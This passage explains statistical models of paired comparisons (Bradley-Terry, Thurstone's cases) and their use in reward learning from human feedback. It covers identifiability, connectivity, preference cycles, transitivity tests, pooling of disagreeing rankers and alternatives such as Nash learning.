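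Language-model data are even sparser, typically containing only N/2 comparisons for N responses. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from random pairs would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. If each response had its own score, Ford's condition would fail even within each pair, because the pairs would be isolated from one another and each would have only one winner.

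Reward models avoid this by calculating the score from features that trajectories share. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and Liu and colleagues point out that fitting it is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features. Suppose the features of a robot's route are its total steps and its steps on carpet. Rankers judge 100 different pairs of routes, and the two routes in each pair have the same length, but one has an extra step on carpet. The difference in features is the same in every pair, so the 100 judgments are equivalent to 100 repeated comparisons of one pair. If rankers prefer the route with less carpet in 69 pairs, each carpet step lowers the fitted score by log(69/31), or 0.80.

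This works only if the rankers' scores depend on the features in a way the model can represent. If rankers also care about spilled coffee but no feature records it, two routes that differ only in spillage will receive the same score. The noise must also have the same distribution for every pair, so that a 69 percent preference always corresponds to the same gap in scores. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) emphasises that a single choice reveals only the direction of a preference. Without further information, the estimate of its strength depends entirely on how the model generalises between comparisons.

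Sharing features does not guarantee finite scores either, because the weights still grow without limit if some weighting scores every winner above its loser. Such a weighting is more likely to exist when there are more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. With at most that many comparisons, some weighting of the features can usually reproduce any set of answers, even random ones.

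### What a fit recovers when the model is wrong

All this assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues start instead from the data, which they describe as a distribution of triplets, each with a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. The preference probability for two responses is the share of their comparisons that the first one wins. The Bradley-Terry model can represent these probabilities if and only if each response has a positive number h such that, for every compared pair,

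(frequency of y beating y′) / (frequency of y′ beating y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The score is then log h. In the example with three trajectories, the odds are 69/31 for A over B and for B over C, so the odds for A over C should be (69/31)² = 4.95. The observed odds are 84/16 = 5.25, a difference that chance could easily produce in 100 judgments.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model always fits if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are statistically independent. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, suppose response A makes up 60 percent of winners and 20 percent of losers, while B makes up 30 percent of each. Their scores are log 3 = 1.10 and 0, and A beats B in 75 percent of their comparisons. The model can also fit when winners and losers are not independent, although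 any preference probabilities it fits could have come from data in which they were.

If a developer draws winners from a "good" source and, independently, losers from a "bad" one, the Bradley-Terry model will fit perfectly even if nobody has compared the responses. The scores may only show which source a response resembles, so a good fit is weak evidence that they measure a ranker's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when a developer produces each winner by editing its loser, because the two are then not independent.

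When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood lost by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The average weights each pair by how often rankers compare it.

These weights can matter a lot. Suppose rankers prefer A to B 69 percent of the time and B to C 69 percent of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No Bradley-Terry scores can match all three rates. The table shows the best fit with unlimited data when rankers compare A with C less often than, as often as, or more often than the other pairs.

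| Comparisons of A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted gap between A and C | Fitted preference for A over B (true rate 69%) | Fitted preference for A over C (true rate 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 1.33 | 66% | 79% |
| The same number | 0.52 | 56% | 63% |
| Ten times as many | 0.07 | 51% | 52% |

The rankers' opinions are identical in all three rows, but the gap between A and C varies almost twentyfold. If the comparisons come from a policy in training, its behaviour determines the weights.

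Pukdee and colleagues tested the result by altering a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that the model no longer fitted them but its closest approximation to them stayed the same. With 131,072 triplets, the learned scores were close to the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 for the altered data. More data would not remove the excess error, because no Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the altered probabilities exactly.

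### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues also analysed how much data a reward model needs when the Bradley-Terry model is right. They measured accuracy by the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. An error in the estimated gap between a pair's scores cannot reverse their order if it is smaller than the true gap, called the margin, so larger margins make learning easier.

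Connectivity describes whether the comparisons can distinguish a wrong reward function from the right one. For any two candidate reward functions, we divide the squared difference between their gaps in the compared pairs by their squared difference across the test responses. Connectivity is the smallest such ratio over all pairs of candidates. If it is low, two reward functions can nearly match on the training comparisons but differ greatly on the test. The bound on the squared error in the estimated gaps is proportional to 1/connectivity.

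When each item has its own score, this measure depends only on which pairs the rankers compare and how often. It is proportional to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a network is, and equals zero if the items split into sets with no comparisons between them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) had already shown that the accuracy of both Case V and Bradley-Terry scores depends on a closely related quantity.

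With Hevner's 20 handwriting specimens, comparing all 190 pairs equally often gives a connectivity of 2.1, and comparing every specimen with one common reference gives 1.05. Comparing each specimen only with its neighbours in a chain gives 0.026, because errors accumulate from link to link.

In simulations with 16 possible responses, Pukdee and colleagues found that accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Redesigning the comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested these models on prompts and responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

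| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP beat the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which suggests that connectivity matters, but the evidence is limited. PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it matched the test. The margins also come from learned rewards, whose size can depend on regularisation and training time.

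### Which pairs to ask about, and how often

Close pairs are the most informative. In the Bradley-Terry model, a judgment's information about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the preference probability. One judgment on an evenly matched pair gives about as much information as 25 judgments on a pair that splits 99 to 1. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) likewise found that asking about responses with similar predicted rewards worked better, as did collecting more of the judgments in early rounds. The experiments used an artificial ranker and treated all judgments as requiring equal effort, although people may need longer for close pairs.

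Favoring close pairs is compatible with the finding that large margins help, because margins are a property of the reward function being learned, while the developer chooses which pairs to show. But a design with only close pairs can turn into a chain, so some pairs should be farther apart.

The best design also depends on how many judgments can be collected. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared several designs with random pairing. When judgments were scarce, a method modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, which match players with similar records, gave the best results. When judgments were almost unlimited, a method based on two voting rules, Borda and Copeland, produced better rankings than random pairing.

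Repeating each comparison makes finite scores more likely. With the true rates of 69, 69 and 84 percent, the chance that the three trajectories have no finite scores falls from 84 percent with one judgment per pair to 12 percent with five and under 1 percent with ten. Precision improves more slowly, since halving a standard error takes four times as many judgments. When features are available, new pairs are usually more informative than repeats because they cover more kinds of trajectory. Some pairs are still worth repeating many times, because only repeats measure the strength of a preference without relying on the features.

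Response times are an easier-to-collect clue to the strength of a preference, since people tend to answer faster when their preference is strong. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues ranked each annotator's comparisons by speed and trained a reward model to assign larger reward gaps to the faster ones. In simulations with artificial response times, this approach matched the standard method's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

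Before fitting separate scores, a researcher should check that the comparisons connect all the items. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a procedure that draws arrows from winners to losers. If a path of arrows runs both ways between two items, the gap between their scores is finite. If a path runs only one way, the gap is infinite. If there is no path either way, the data leave the gap undetermined. A standard algorithm checks every pair in time proportional to the cube of the number of items. If a researcher skips this check and the data would have failed it, the fitting procedure usually runs until it reaches its step limit.

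Language-model data fail the check because rankers normally compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reward's zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons this way and argue for also comparing responses across prompts.

A neural network produces a reward for any trajectory, so one cannot tell from its output that a connection is missing. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one can look for features, or combinations of them, on which the compared trajectories never differ. Arrival at the desk was one such feature in the robot example. If longer responses are always more polite by the same proportion, the comparisons cannot separate the value of length from the value of politeness. The network's starting values and the regularisation then determine the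 weights.

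## Testing whether one scale fits the rankings

A fitting procedure can return scores even when no scale describes the choices. Suppose rankers prefer trajectory A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. Each trajectory then wins half of its comparisons overall. The Bradley-Terry fit matches each item's total wins, so it gives all three the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Mosteller's averaging also gives equal scores, because each trajectory's deviates, 0.52 and −0.52, average to zero. These scores imply indifference, although the rankers have a clear preference in every pair.

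### Where cycles come from

Some cycles arise by chance. In the earlier example, where the true preference rates are 69, 69 and 84 percent, a single judgment per pair can produce a cycle. Repeating the comparisons makes such cycles disappear from the majority choices.

A single ranker's preferences can also form a cycle that more data would only confirm. Suppose someone watches a robot carry coffee and ignores differences in spillage of 1 ml or less. Route A takes 10 seconds and spills 3 ml, B takes 11 seconds and spills 2 ml, and C takes 12 seconds and spills 1 ml. The ranker prefers A to B and B to C because the first route in each pair is faster, but prefers C to A because C spills 2 ml less.

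Pooling people's rankings can create a cycle even when no individual ranking contains one. If one third of rankers order the routes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the 1780s.

Preference rates are sometimes high enough to rule out pooling. Any single order agrees with at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so the three rates can't add up to more than 200 percent in any mix of people with consistent orders. In the opening example they add up to 210 percent, so at least some rankers must have cyclic preferences.

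### Stochastic transitivity

Because rankers may judge the same pair differently each time, psychologists define transitivity in terms of probabilities. Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Three increasingly strict conditions set a minimum for how often A should beat C.

| Stochastic transitivity | A must beat C at least | If A beats B 70% and B beats C 80% of the time |
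|---|---|---|
| Weak | half the time | 50% |
| Moderate | as often as the smaller of the two rates | 70% |
| Strong | as often as the larger of the two rates | 80% |

Case V and the Bradley-Terry model both imply the strong condition. The score gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. When neither of those gaps is negative, the sum is at least as large as either, and a larger gap never lowers the probability that the higher-scored item is preferred. The same holds for any increasing link function.

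Unequal dispersions can break the strong condition. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The impressions A and B make vary little between viewings, so each has a dispersion of 0.5, while C is long and uneven and has a dispersion of 3. If impressions are uncorrelated (Thurstone's Case III), A beats B 92 percent of the time and B beats C 63 percent of the time, but A beats C only 74 percent of the time.

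The moderate condition holds in every version of Thurstone's law with normal impressions. The normal deviate for A over C is the total score gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. That standard deviation is at most the sum of the standard deviations for the pairs A–B and B–C. The deviate is therefore at least (gap 1 + gap 2)/(deviation 1 + deviation 2), which lies between the deviates for A over B and B over C. If the weak condition is violated, no model in Thurstone's family fits, whereas a violation of the strong condition may only mean that some trajectories are harder to judge than others.

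### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting the cycles, which they called circular triads, when one ranker judges every pair once. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Two of the eight are cycles, so a ranker who answers at random produces a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average.

The count depends only on the number of wins. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, and an item with w wins fills this role in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples gives

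circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

Hevner's 20 handwriting specimens form 1,140 triples. Random answers would produce 285 cycles on average, and no set of answers could produce more than 330. Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the observed number of cycles to the maximum. Software documented by the University of Tübingen reports the coefficient with a significance test against random choice.

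Producing fewer cycles than random choice is only weak evidence that one scale fits, and the count does not distinguish accidental cycles from systematic ones. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, one judgment per pair will show a cycle only 37 percent of the time. Otherwise, the answers form a consistent ranking.

### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce systematic cycles in people's choices among five gambles. Gamble a offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with gamble e, an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but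 to take the better chance when the gambles were far apart in the series.

Eighteen Harvard students took a screening test. The eight who showed this pattern returned for five weekly sessions and judged each pair 20 times in all. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected it for five. One student chose a over b 75 percent of the time, b over c 85 percent, c over d 80 percent and d over e 85 percent, but a over e only 15 percent. In an interview, another student described the predicted rule almost exactly but did not think it would lead to intransitive choices.

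According to *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution in his statistical tests. With the right one, only one violation of transitivity was significant. But in 2005, a Bayesian comparison of models by Myung and colleagues favored Tversky's account.

Regenwetter and colleagues also object to using the weak condition to test transitivity. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearest of three meeting places. Her order is consistent on each day, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which is Condorcet's paradox within one person. They therefore tested whether a person's choices could come from some mixture of consistent orders. For five options or fewer,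 this is possible exactly when every triple obeys the 200 percent limit, known as the triangle inequality.

By this standard, only one of Tversky's eight students deviated significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 data sets violated the condition significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student. Counting cycles would have been misleading, because the two violating data sets contained 29 and 46 circular triads out of 200 triples, while some that fitted contained as many as 55. *Risky decision making* lists two more studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

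This evidence doesn't rule out systematic cycles. A mixture of transitive orders can produce the same choice probabilities as a cycle in which each option is chosen over the next up to two thirds of the time, so a person who really cycles at that strength would pass the test. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) also show that some random ways of choosing produce few observed cycles, even with no fixed transitive preference behind them.

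Other materials produce cycles more readily. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox that also affects comparisons of policies. Suppose policy A earns a return of 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7. A ranker who always prefers the trajectory with the higher return will choose A's over B's in five of the nine possible pairings, and will choose B's over C's and C's over A's equally often. The trajectories fit a scale perfectly and all three policies have an average return of 5, but the policies form a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference among their lotteries, even after they considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

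The dispute over whether people are "truly" intransitive matters less for reward learning than for psychology. A ranker whose order changes from day to day may be rational each time, but no single reward function reproduces the combined choices.

### Mosteller's test and what it misses

Mosteller's chi-square test compares the observed preference rates with those that Case V predicts. It converts each rate p into the angle θ = arcsin √p, in degrees. With n judgments per pair, the sampling variance of this angle is about 821/n, almost regardless of the true rate. The test statistic is

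χ² = n Σ (θ_fitted − θ_observed)² / 821

where the sum runs over all pairs. For k items it has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, and a large value means that the scale fits badly. Mosteller illustrated the test with the eight baseball teams of the 1948 American League, which played about 22 games per pair. The statistic was 14.8 with 21 degrees of freedom, a good fit.

The test can detect strong cycles with few judgments. For the 70 percent cycle, about 16 judgments per pair give it an 80 percent chance of rejecting Case V at the 5 percent level. Detecting smaller inconsistencies takes far more data. Mosteller calculated that with three closely spaced items and 48 judgments per pair, the test would reject Case V only about 16 percent of the time if a rate were off by 12.5 percentage points.

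Some violations of the model's assumptions hardly affect the test statistic. Mosteller wrote that the test is very poor at detecting noise that isn't normal, so it offers little help in choosing a link function. It can also miss a single item with an unusual dispersion if that item lies near the middle of the scale. With at least five items, researchers can let the dispersions differ and still test whether one dimension is enough. If the correlations can vary too, the model has more unknowns than there are preference rates.

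Differences between judges cause a more serious problem, because they make the test accept Case V too readily. Bock (1958) explained why in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*. If a sample happens to contain many people who like A, A does better than expected against every rival. The errors in the preference rates are therefore correlated, and much of the error goes into A's fitted score instead of appearing as misfit. Bock showed that limits on the size of this effect make a valid test possible in some cases. Mosteller noticed a similar effect in baseball results, which usually fitted Case V too well, and suspected that the mixture of home and away games was responsible. The total wins of a team that wins 75 percent of its home games and 25 percent of its away games vary less than those of a team with an even chance in every game.

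Descriptive measures of fit can be even worse. William Revelle warns of this in the Personality Project's *Thurstone Case V scaling*, the manual page for a function in the R package psych. His example fits a scale to 100 random orders of five items. The fit is almost perfect, although the data are meaningless, because random orders give preference rates near 50 percent and equal scores predict rates of exactly 50 percent. The package's fit index divides the squared errors by the squared rates, so a typical error of 5 percentage points on a rate of 50 percent lowers the index by only 0.01.

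A good fit should therefore be followed by a test of whether the items differ at all, such as the one Bradley and Terry provided. Random orders pass the test of fit but show no difference between items. The 70 percent cycle also shows no difference, but fails the test of fit.

### Misfit without a cycle

Preferences can fail to fit one scale without forming a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split preferences into a linear part, which comes from differences in scores, and a cyclic part. Preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates. The table applies this split to the log-odds of A over C in four of the examples. The cyclic part is one third of the difference between the sum of the log-odds for A over B and B over C and the log-odds for A over C.

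| Rates for A over B, B over C, A over C | Linear part | Cyclic part | Log-odds of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, 69%, 84% | 1.64 | 0.02 | 1.66 |
| 92%, 63%, 74% | 1.69 | −0.64 | 1.05 |
| 69%, 69%, 50% | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 70%, 70%, 30% | 0 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

The second row comes from Case III, which includes an uneven trajectory. Its cyclic part is larger than the third row's, but its linear part is large enough to keep the order intact. A developer could still use a single scale there to get the order, but not the sizes of the gaps.

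### Data that cannot show a cycle

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005) point out in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data* that any ranking can be converted into paired comparisons, but not every set of paired comparisons can be converted into a ranking. Four items form six pairs, which have 64 possible sets of answers, and only 24 of these correspond to a ranking. The other 40 contain at least one cycle, which a person giving a full ranking can't express.

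Data collected as rankings therefore cannot test whether a ranker is transitive. If a developer asks annotators to put six responses in order and then splits each order into 15 comparisons, every annotator will appear consistent. The 15 comparisons are also not independent, so a test that treats them as separate judgments will exaggerate the evidence. Majority cycles can still appear when several annotators rank the same responses, but the percentages around a cycle of three responses can never add up to more than 200 percent.

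Typical language-model data have the opposite weakness. With only two responses per prompt and one judgment per pair, they contain no triples to check. The developer can detect inconsistency only through features that different responses share, and can't easily distinguish it from a poor choice of features. A direct test requires some prompts with at least three responses, all pairs judged separately, and several judgments per pair from the same ranker.

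### Pooling rankers who disagree

Thurstone accepted pooling people's judgments only if prejudices did not split the group. Revelle's manual page similarly assumes that people act as "random replicates of each other". Opposed factions violate this assumption, but the pooled data may not show it.

Suppose each ranker follows one of two Bradley-Terry scales. On the first, held by 60 percent of rankers, A is preferred to B and B to C with 90 percent probability each. The other 40 percent hold the opposite scale. The pooled rates are 58 percent for A over B, 58 percent for B over C and 60 percent for A over C. Given the first two rates, a single scale would predict 66 percent for A over C. Mosteller's test would need about 1,500 independent judgments per pair for an 80 percent chance of detecting this discrepancy, compared with 16 for the 70 percent cycle. A reader would infer from the fitted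 scores that everyone mildly prefers A.

One remedy is to fit a separate scale for each group without knowing who belongs to which group. For full rankings, researchers often use a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by drawing the top item with probability proportional to its worth, then drawing the next from the remaining items, and so on. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of k such models is not identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer items, so different combinations of groups and scales can produce the same distribution of rankings.

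Two groups therefore require at least four items, and Zhao and colleagues proved that four are enough. They mention an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs among rankings of five candidates. Four blocs would require at least eight candidates, so quite different blocs might explain the votes equally well. The problem is often milder in practice. With ten items and up to 24 groups, for instance, it arises only for exceptional values of the worths and group sizes.

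These results assume full rankings. Anonymous paired comparisons contain less information, and opposite preferences can look like indifference in them, as with the two judges of roast pork. Recording who made each judgment is a simple way to distinguish opposite preferences from indifference.

### The voting rule hidden in the fit

If the factions stay pooled, the learned reward amounts to the result of a vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) identifies the voting rule as Borda count, which is an item's average probability of beating the other items. When rankers compare all pairs equally often and each item can receive any score, the Bradley-Terry model orders the items by their Borda counts.

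This follows because the fit matches total wins. If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model predicts that A will do better than B against every rival and in their direct comparison, so A must have the higher total.

Borda counts can place one trajectory above another that most rankers prefer. Suppose 60 percent of rankers order three trajectories A, B, C and 40 percent order them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival, for an average of 60 percent. B wins 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The fitted model puts B first and predicts that 58 percent prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A. Without C in the data, A would come first. The learned order of two trajectories can therefore depend on which other trajectories the developer included. It can also depend on the rankers' honesty, because people can gain under Borda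 counts by misreporting their preferences.

Pooling also discards how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 percent gain 20 units. Including it raises average utility by 3.2, but leaving it out gets a Bradley-Terry score that is higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Pooled learning recovers the order if individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same, reasonably regular distribution for every item, much as in Case V.

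Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each response. The simpler version estimates a mean and a variance and uses the Case III formula, so a large variance flags a response on which rankers may disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The means accounted for 89 percent of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77 percent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent in the combined data. The method thus detected the conflict without being given the instruction each annotator had received.

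This can also make the reward model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of the prompts. A more flexible version of their method, which judged responses by the low end of the distribution, did so for 13 percent, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 percentage points lower.

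### When shared features overrule everyone

If everyone prefers A to B, a Borda count gives A the higher score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this guarantee disappears when the reward is a weighted sum of features. They proved that Bradley-Terry and a broad class of methods that minimise a convex loss fail two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the learned order to respect every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority's choice in every pair whenever some available reward function can do so.

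A learned reward can violate unanimity by penalising a quality that every ranker likes. In a simplified example, all rankers like clear responses, but 60 percent like detail and 40 percent dislike it, and all of them care more about detail than clarity. In one kind of comparison, the first response has one extra unit of detail, and 60 percent prefer it. In the other, the first response has two extra units of detail and one extra unit of clarity, and again 60 percent prefer it. The Bradley-Terry fit gives each unit of detail a weight of log(60/40), or 0.41. Two units should then add 0.81, but the second comparison also implies a gap of only 0.41, so the fit gives clarity a weight of −0.41. This happens because the model treats the size of the majority as the strength of a preference.

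Some methods restore both properties. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that starts from unanimous preferences and then counts majority wins. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) achieves the same by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm that produces fewer violations than Bradley-Terry on artificial and real preferences, including data with cycles.

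Richer features don't necessarily solve the problem, because they can also reveal cycles. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that give different responses the same description. The agreement cost arises when no single reward fits the preferences as seen through those features. In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. If the features can't distinguish two of the responses, the model must predict 50 percent for that pair. If the features distinguish all three, the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Differences in reward around a cycle always add up to zero, so no single reward can fit these preferences exactly.

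Dong and colleagues fitted rewards to artificial data and to human preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, varying the number of feature dimensions. As the number rose, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, adding features to the existing set can't increase the total loss, because the reward could ignore them. An intermediate optimum must therefore reflect limits on the data, the fitting or the permitted rewards.

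### Cycles in recent human and AI judgments

Developers of reward models often treat cycles as labelling errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and uses Bradley-Terry as a smooth approximation. Its procedure looks for clusters of inconsistent labels and corrects or downweights those that contradict a model trained on human-verified data. This may remove many mistakes, but it can also remove real disagreement. The result of a test of fit on the cleaned data then reflects the cleaning more than people's preferences.

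AI rankers are becoming more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the probability of a cycle in the choices of 20 language models. On a set of Quora questions, more capable models were less likely to cycle (correlation −0.67). They also had stronger preferences.

Part of the trend may come from position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt. A model with this bias can produce cycles without having cyclic preferences. Excluding six models with a strong position bias left a correlation of −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. Developers can reduce the bias's effect by presenting every pair in both orders. A low rate of cycles makes it more likely that a scale fits an AI ranker's preferences, but it doesn't show that those preferences match people's.

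### Preferences without a reward function

A developer who expects real cycles can train a general preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often the first will win without giving either a score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that several alternatives to Bradley-Terry, including some that score multiple qualities separately, still assume transitivity. It describes an efficient general model that gives each response a list of numbers and combines the lists for two responses so that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result.

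In the simplest case, each response is an arrow (x, y) on a plane, and the log-odds of the first response beating the second are x₁y₂ − y₁x₂. Three arrows of length 0.99, spaced evenly around a circle, reproduce the 70 percent cycle, which giving each response a single score cannot do.

Training then needs a new goal, since there is no reward to maximise. In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies, each optimised to produce the response that rankers prefer. The solution is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the 70 percent cycle, this policy chooses A, B and C with equal probability. Any one of the three responses then wins 70 percent of the time against one of the others, 30 percent against the other and 50 percent against itself, which averages to half. An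 equilibrium can be difficult to find because the policies may keep cycling through responses as each adapts to the other.

When a majority prefers one response to every other, the equilibrium policy always chooses it. In the example where Borda counts put B first, Nash learning would choose A, which 60 percent of rankers prefer to either alternative. But Nash learning doesn't help a minority with strong preferences. The college chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant, because 80 percent of users prefer answers that don't mention it.

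Giving up the reward function also has disadvantages. A general preference model can predict how often one policy's trajectories will beat another's, but it doesn't separately measure how good either policy is. Without such a measure, the developer can't average a policy's value over uncertain outcomes, or track its progress except against a chosen opponent. The model also generally can't divide a preference between whole trajectories among their steps. A model trained on comparisons of routes may predict that going around the carpet beats crossing it, without assigning a reward of −3 to each step on the carpet. An agent with that reward function could add up the rewards along a route through a different building, whereas an agent with only the preference model would have to compare whole routes.

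## Fixing the zero and the unit of the scale

Paired comparisons do not determine the zero or the unit of a scale, even when one scale fits the choices. This matters little for ranking handwriting. But when developers train an agent on the scores, training uses the reward as a number with a definite size, so they must choose a zero and a unit, and they often do so without noticing.

### The ranker's noise as the unit

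The zero is arbitrary because the models depend only on differences between scores. The sign of a trajectory's reward therefore doesn't indicate whether the trajectory is good or bad.

The ranker's inconsistency sets the unit of the scale. Suppose a casual ranker and a careful ranker both value the route around the carpet 1 unit more than the route across it. The casual ranker chooses the route around 73 percent of the time, while the careful ranker, who has half as much noise, chooses it 88 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a gap of 1 for the casual ranker and 2 for the careful one, although their values are identical.

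Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, include the noise in the formula as a separate quantity q:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j)/q))

Multiplying every reward and the noise scale q by the same positive number changes no choice probability, so only the ratio of the reward gap to q can be estimated from choices. The Bradley-Terry model sets q to 1, which makes one unit of reward about 0.55 standard deviations of the difference between two noise terms. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) also fixes the noise scale instead of estimating it.

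A small fitted gap can mean that the ranker cares little about the difference or pays little attention to it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations. Comparisons alone also cannot separate reward from default habits, such as favouring familiar formats. When rankers judge each pair only once, regularisation and training time may set the size of the scores instead of the rankers' noise.

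### Counting unknowns in Thurstone's five cases

Thurstone compared the number of unknowns with the number of equations, one for each pair of specimens. With n specimens, taking one specimen's score as the zero and its dispersion as the unit leaves 2(n − 1) unknowns, plus any correlations.

If every pair has its own correlation, each new equation brings a new unknown, and the unknowns always outnumber the equations. Thurstone called this version of the problem "insoluble". His five cases make it soluble by adding assumptions.

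| Case | Assumptions | Unknowns | Fewest specimens |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One judge, same correlation for every pair | 2n − 1 | 5 (9 unknowns, 10 equations) |
| II | As in Case I, but with a group of judges | 2n − 1 | 5 (9 unknowns, 10 equations) |
| III | No correlation | 2n − 2 | 4 (6 unknowns, 6 equations) |
| IV | No correlation, similar dispersions | 2n − 2 | 4 (6 unknowns, 6 equations) |
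| V | No correlation, equal dispersions | n − 1 | 2 (1 unknown, 1 equation) |

Case IV has as many unknowns as Case III, but its equations are easier to solve. It replaces √(σ_i² + σ_j²) with 0.707(σ_i + σ_j), which makes the equations linear. The approximation is good when the dispersions are similar. For dispersions of 1 and 1.5, the error is 2 percent. Thurstone expected this case to be the most useful in future work.

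Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Mosteller showed that when dispersions are equal, a common correlation affects only the unit of the scale. If a researcher applies Case I to specimens whose dispersions happen to be equal, any common correlation fits as well as any other once the scores are rescaled, so the researcher can't determine the correlation however many specimens there are.

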